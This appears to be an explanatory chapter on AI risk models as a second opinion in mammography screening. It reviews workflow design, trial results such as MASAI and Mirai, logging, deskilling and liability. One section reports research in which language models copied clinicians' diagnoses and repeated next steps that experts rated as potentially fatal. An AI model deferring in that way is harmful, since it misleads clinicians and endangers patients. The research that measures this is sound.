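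The clinic also has to test the threshold on its own patients. Chung, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, describe an earlier project whose threshold flagged 14% of women in past data but 29% in live use. A clinic that had planned its staffing for 14% would have had about twice as many flagged women as it expected.

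### The clinician writes down a judgement first

The radiologist reads the mammogram and finds nothing wrong. The form also has a field for estimated future risk, which a normal report usually lacks. She considers the patient's age, breast density and family history, writes "about 3%, routine screening", and locks the entry before the software shows her its score.

The locked entry lets the clinic check later whether the score changed the clinician's decision, and whether the change was an improvement. It is also a precaution against deferring to the model, which is why Xu and colleagues recommended this order after their dermatology experiments.

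There is little evidence that this order makes doctors more accurate, and one experiment suggests the opposite. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature, on 82 difficult hormone and metabolism cases. On its own, PULSE's first diagnosis was right in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for junior specialists and 23% for residents.

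Five junior specialists then used PULSE serially, diagnosing each case alone before reading PULSE's answer and revising their own. Three other junior specialists and three residents used it concurrently, with its answer available from the start. The serial group's first diagnoses were right in 48% to 56% of cases, compared with 45% to 60% for the concurrent specialists and 49% to 62% for the concurrent residents, so concurrent use did as well or better.

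The serial doctors also ended up closer to PULSE. Of the 35 cases PULSE got wrong, each serial doctor's final answer was right on at most 3, while the concurrent doctors were each right on between 3 and 14. Huang and colleagues think that advice arriving after a doctor has formed an opinion strongly sways her towards the model's answer. The study had only eleven doctors, with different people in the two groups, so differences in ability could explain much of this gap.

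Writing a judgement first did not keep the doctors' final answers independent of the model. Only the first entry is independent, so the clinic should use that entry, not the revised one, to decide whether the doctor and the model disagree.

### Keeping the model's score independent of the clinician

Clinicians can also influence the model. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested eight language models in 21 configurations on 61 published hospital cases. Each model first listed possible diagnoses from the case description alone. It then received the same description with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

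When the clinician's list came from an expert and contained the right diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that part of this gain comes from copying. A copied answer does not help as a second opinion, even when it is right, because the clinician already had it.

When the list left out the right diagnosis, the models' accuracy fell by 5.4 points on average. GPT-4o, an older model, lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points when it answered without a reasoning stage and 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings. Newer models that reason at length may be less influenced by the list, although the pattern did not hold for every model family.

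On average, the models also repeated 32% of the clinician's next steps that expert reviewers had rated as potentially fatal. Running each model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut this to 5%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also recovered much of the lost accuracy. A clinic that wants a second opinion can more simply withhold the clinician's view until the model's output is in the log.

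That is not enough for a model that reads the patient's record, because the record already contains clinicians' opinions. A doctor who suspects an infection orders a blood test, and the order itself is a clue. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays. Its models used only administrative data and the activity of the care team, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes, yet they performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record.

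Yang and colleagues' main example is an early version of a sepsis alarm made by Epic, a company that sells hospital record systems. Its AUC was 0.62 for all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When researchers left out predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, no better than chance. In a similar test, the AUC of an updated version hardly changed, going from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, so a hospital has to check the version it uses. Yang and colleagues add that leaving out predictions also changes which patients remain, so the size of the drop does not measure how much the model relied on doctors' judgement.

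Suppose a doctor suspects pancreatic cancer and orders a tumour marker test, and the order itself raises the patient's risk score. If she takes the higher score as confirmation, she counts her own suspicion twice. This differs from the leakage that spoiled the first model for children's head injuries, where notes contained the answer, because the test order is legitimately in the record when the model runs.

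Yang and colleagues want developers to find out why each important input is in the record, and to test the model on predictions made before anyone recorded a suspicion. Removing orders from the inputs would not be enough, because a worried team also measures blood pressure more often. A model that uses only screening mammograms is less exposed to this problem, because women have those on a schedule. But the image itself can still show a trace of earlier suspicion, such as the metal clip from a biopsy.

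### What independent errors are worth

In a hypothetical clinic, 30 of 1,000 patients will develop cancer within five years. The clinician flags 18 of the 30 and the model flags 21. Each also flags 97 (10%) of the 970 patients who will stay healthy. If their errors are independent, they both miss 30 × 12/30 × 9/30 = 3.6 cancers on average. The rest of the table uses the same calculation.

| Who flags the patient | Future cancer | No cancer | Total |
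|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 12.6 | 9.7 | 22.3 |
| Clinician only | 5.4 | 87.3 | 92.7 |
| Model only | 8.4 | 87.3 | 95.7 |
| Neither | 3.6 | 785.7 | 789.3 |

If the clinic acts whenever the clinician or the model flags a patient, it catches about 26 cancers instead of the clinician's 18, but false alarms rise from 97 to about 184. The clinician and the model disagree about 188 patients, about 14 of whom later develop cancer.

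Suppose the model catches every cancer the clinician catches, plus three more. Acting on either flag then catches only 21 cancers, the same as the model alone. If the false alarms are still independent, the clinic has about 178 disagreements to settle, and only three of them involve a cancer. The second opinion takes almost as much work as before and finds far less.

Real clinics probably fall between these cases, since a tumour behind dense tissue is hard for both a radiologist and a network to see. Both hypothetical readers also catch a larger share of future cancers than Mirai did at Massachusetts General Hospital. A hospital can't tell from the clinician's and the model's separate accuracies how far their errors overlap. It can find out only by comparing locked first judgements and scores with the same patients' later outcomes.

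### What appears on the screen

The software gives the patient a score of 6.2%, the average score from five copies of the network that differ only in their random starting points. Their separate scores are 4.4%, 5.3%, 6.1%, 7.0% and 8.2%. The screen should show that spread, because one score falls below the clinic's threshold. It also shows a box on the upper outer part of the left breast and a list of the risk factors the model used, including the new weight.

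Clinicians tend to regard a measure of certainty as part of the explanation, according to earlier interviews that Bakumenko and colleagues cite. A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Some cases are hard to predict from any data, and the clinician may want more tests. In other cases the model has seen too few similar patients, and the software may do better to give no score. The spread between the predictions of the model's five copies mainly reflects how much training varies, so it can be narrow even when all five are wrong.

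How much explanation to put beside the score depends on the user and the case. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. They valued explanations most for complicated or unfamiliar cases, and some thought junior staff needed them more. Explanations mattered less once people were familiar with a tool.

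The interviewers also showed the clinicians two patients with correct warnings of deterioration, each explained by two methods that gave different factors or ranked them differently. These differences did not much concern the clinicians, provided the warnings were accurate. But every warning in the exercise was correct, so the interviews do not show whether an explanation would have helped clinicians reject a wrong one. A clinician also usually cannot know whether a prediction is accurate while seeing the patient.

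### Three ways to settle a disagreement

When a radiologist records a risk of 3% and the software shows 6.2%, on opposite sides of the 5% threshold, the clinic needs a rule, set beforehand, for handling the disagreement. Radiologists who decide case by case whether to listen to the model will be tempted to follow it when it agrees with them and dismiss it when it doesn't, so the second opinion will change very little.

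Under one rule, a second clinician decides the cases where the first clinician and the model disagree. In the invented clinic, suppose the second clinician is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors. She would confirm 60% of the 14 cancers among the 188 disagreements and 10% of the false alarms. Including the patients flagged by both the first clinician and the model, the clinic would act on about 21 cancers and 27 false alarms, compared with 18 cancers and 97 false alarms for the first clinician alone. The main benefit of arbitration is therefore fewer false alarms, but it misses about five cancers that the clinic would have caught by acting on either flag.

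A second radiologist who opens the hypothetical patient's mammogram sees the same normal tissue, with a box drawn on it. She can rule out a positioning error or a skin fold, but otherwise has little basis for choosing between the risk estimates of 3% and 6.2%.

Further testing brings new information. The best evidence comes from ScreenTrustMRI, the Swedish trial of the AISmartDensity model, and results comparing its participants with women who had no MRI are now available. Gudmundsson (2026) reports in the Swedish news article *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* that the model scored the mammograms of 59,810 women with normal screening results and rated 4,555 of them (7.6%) as high risk. The researchers randomly assigned the 1,315 high-risk women who took part to an offer of MRI or to ordinary screening.

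The researchers counted late detections over 27 months. These were cancers that appeared between screening rounds, invasive tumours larger than 15 mm and cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) gives the rates as 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without. If the two groups were about the same size, that is roughly 3 women with MRI and 17 without. The rate was just under 3 per 1,000 among women the model had rated as low risk.

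According to the trial's earlier results, MRI found no cancer in more than nine in ten of the women scanned, so the benefit came from the few whose tumours the radiologists had not seen. There were few late detections, fewer than a third of the high-risk women took part, and the model is still a research tool, not approved for clinical use. The trial also does not show that fewer women die. AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) describes another study in which MRI screening found more early cancers in high-risk women but did not reduce the rate of advanced ones.

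The third rule lets the software abstain. The clinic might show a score only if at least four of the five copies give scores on the same side of the threshold. Abstention avoids arguments about borderline scores, but if the model abstains mostly on hard cases, patients lose the second opinion when they might need it most. Kelly therefore pairs abstention with referral for human review. A clinic could send these cases to a second clinician, and it should count them, since a rising number may mean that the patients or the machines have changed.

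Four of this patient's five scores are above 5%, so the model does not abstain. The clinic's rule is to offer an MRI, which she accepts. The scan is clear, but this shows only that she has no visible cancer now. Nobody can yet say whether 3% or 6.2% was the better estimate of her five-year risk, so she and the radiologist agree on a mammogram in one year instead of two.

### Double reading and the MASAI trial

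European breast screening programmes have for many years had rules for settling disagreements between their two readers, often by bringing in a third reader or a panel. Chae (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that independent double reading doubles the labour, although the vast majority of examinations are normal.

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, is the best test of replacing part of that labour with software. The software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. The comparison group had ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced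 breast cancers* (2026) gives the raw counts.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers appear between a normal screening result and the next screening round. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more of them in the AI group. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This is good evidence that the software did not make interval cancers much more common, but it does not establish that the software reduced them, though news reports often say it did. Radiologists did 44% less reading for the AI group.

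In the table, screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the others would presumably have been found at a later screening round, and some might never have harmed the woman. AJMC (2026) lists the single screening round among the trial's limits, and the next round should help to distinguish these cases. The trial also used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

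MASAI studied detection rather than future risk, and its workflow differed from the one described here. The radiologists saw the software's marks while they read the mammograms, and for low-risk women the software replaced a second, independent reader.

Other designs remove still more human reading. Chae describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations in which radiologists would have read only those that the software rated as high risk. This would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Dropping one of two readers cuts human reading by at most 50%, so under this scheme many women would have received only the software's opinion.

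England has begun recruiting for EDITH, a larger trial of AI-assisted breast cancer screening (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

### Mirai in a safety-net clinic

Few researchers have prospectively used a deep learning risk score to change patients' care the same day. Chung and colleagues did so with Mirai at an urban American public hospital where many patients are uninsured or publicly insured. Women often waited weeks for follow-up after an abnormal mammogram. The software calculated each woman's one-year breast cancer risk during her visit and flagged those above a threshold meant to select the top 10%. On some days, staff offered flagged women an immediate reading and, if necessary,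 further imaging before they went home. On other days, flagged women received usual care for comparison.

Mirai flagged 525 of 4,145 women (12.7%), close to the planned share. On days with the fast service, it flagged 115 women, and 100 of them agreed to take part.

| Median time from the mammogram, or share | Fast service | Flagged, usual care |
|---|---|---|
| To the result | 13 minutes | 192 minutes |
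| To the end of further imaging | 1.3 hours | 36 days |
| To a biopsy | 20 days | 59 days |
| Women recalled for further imaging | 31% | 21.5% |

Six of the 100 women had cancer. Their median time to biopsy was under 6 days, compared with 74 days for the ten flagged women whose cancers the hospital found under usual care. Waiting times for everybody else did not change noticeably. The wait was shorter because staff read the mammograms immediately. Mirai picked a group small enough for them to manage, and that group contained 17 of the 25 cancers found at screening. The other eight women with cancer were not flagged and would have waited as usual.

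Chung and colleagues showed the radiologists no marks on the images, to limit automation bias. But the radiologists knew that the women in the fast service had high scores, and they recalled 31% of them, against 21.5% of the flagged women on other days. Chung and colleagues suggest that this knowledge may have contributed to the higher rate, along with the convenience of having the woman still in the building. If so, the flag alone influenced the radiologists' readings, and a second-opinion workflow would have to hide it until the radiologist had entered her own judgement.

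The study also shows how much a workflow depends on people. A research coordinator had to find flagged women before they left, and missed five. Staff had no time for an immediate reading in four cases, and two women could not wait. A technical fault delayed one alert by a day. Testing the model on past images would not reveal these problems.

### What to record and what to feed back

The clinic logs each step as it happens. For the invented patient, the entries might read as follows.

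| Entry | Invented patient |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Four views taken today; weight updated by nurse |
| First judgement, locked | 10:42, about 3%, routine screening |
| Model output | 10:43, version 2.3, 6.2% (copies 4.4% to 8.2%) |
| Rule applied | Clinician below 5%, model above: offer MRI |
| Decision and reason | MRI accepted; next mammogram in one year because the estimates differ |
| Outcome | MRI clear; check cancer registry each year for five years |

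The times show that the first judgement came before the score. The version number matters because a vendor's update can change scores for the same images. The workflow must also store the inputs as they stood at 10:43, since somebody may correct the record later. Yang and colleagues require this when testing a model, because the final database may contain results that were not yet available when the model ran.

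The workflow should let clinicians explain their decisions in a sentence of free text, especially when they override the model. If twenty overrides in a month mention implants, the clinic has found a group for whom the model does not work and can add it to the first check.

Feeding back outcomes is harder, because a five-year prediction takes five years to check and the log alone is misleading. Flagged women have MRI scans, so the clinic finds their cancers early. Women whom neither the clinician nor the model flagged have no extra test, so the 3.6 cancers that both missed in the invented clinic are found only if somebody looks for them, for instance in a cancer registry. Treatment also distorts the results. If women with high scores take a preventive drug and fewer of them develop cancer, the model will seem to have overestimated their risk, and retraining it on those results would lower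 the scores of such women.

Someone also has to act on the results. In Kelly's scheme, developers make explicit claims about performance, the hospital checks them, and a breach triggers a response the hospital agreed on in advance, up to suspending the model. A breach could be a statistically significant worsening of calibration since the model went into use. Many such measures have no accepted limit, so each hospital has to set its own. A small hospital may see too few cancers in a year to notice a fault.

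### Time, skill and liability

A second opinion added to the usual reading takes more time, whereas MASAI saved time by dropping a reader. Suppose recording a first judgement takes half a minute and settling a disagreement takes five minutes. For 1,000 patients, the judgements take 8 hours and the 188 disagreements nearly 16, so the clinic needs three extra working days. A higher threshold reduces the number of disagreements but misses some cancers. Cases that need more thought take much longer. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, residents working alone spent about 4 minutes on each case, junior specialists about 6 and the senior specialist more than 7.

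The best-known evidence that clinicians lose skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI to spot polyps. Without the software, these doctors found at least one precancerous polyp in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. The effect may also differ in mammography.

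A radiologist who must lock in her own judgement before seeing the score practises reading unaided on every case. The Polish study did not test this remedy, and a radiologist who knows that the software will check her work may still look less carefully. A decline would at least show up in the log, which contains her unaided judgements from every year.

Liability is less settled, and Kelly says the promises between developer and hospital do not define it. In the United States, a court generally asks whether a doctor met the standard of care, and a logged warning could count against a doctor who ignored it. In an experiment published in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Participants were more likely to find the radiologist at fault if an AI tool had flagged the abnormality than if no AI had been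 used. Telling participants how often the tool was wrong weakened the effect.

The European Union's revised product liability directive counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A patient harmed by a faulty risk model may therefore have a claim against its manufacturer. National law still determines whether a doctor was negligent in following or overriding the score.

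If the invented patient develops cancer in year four, her lawyer will point to the 6.2% risk score. Yet if the model is well calibrated, about 94 in 100 women with that score do not develop cancer within five years, and a clinic that gave all of them every available test would harm some of them. The radiologist can use the log to defend herself if it shows that she followed the clinic's rule, but it would also show if she had not.
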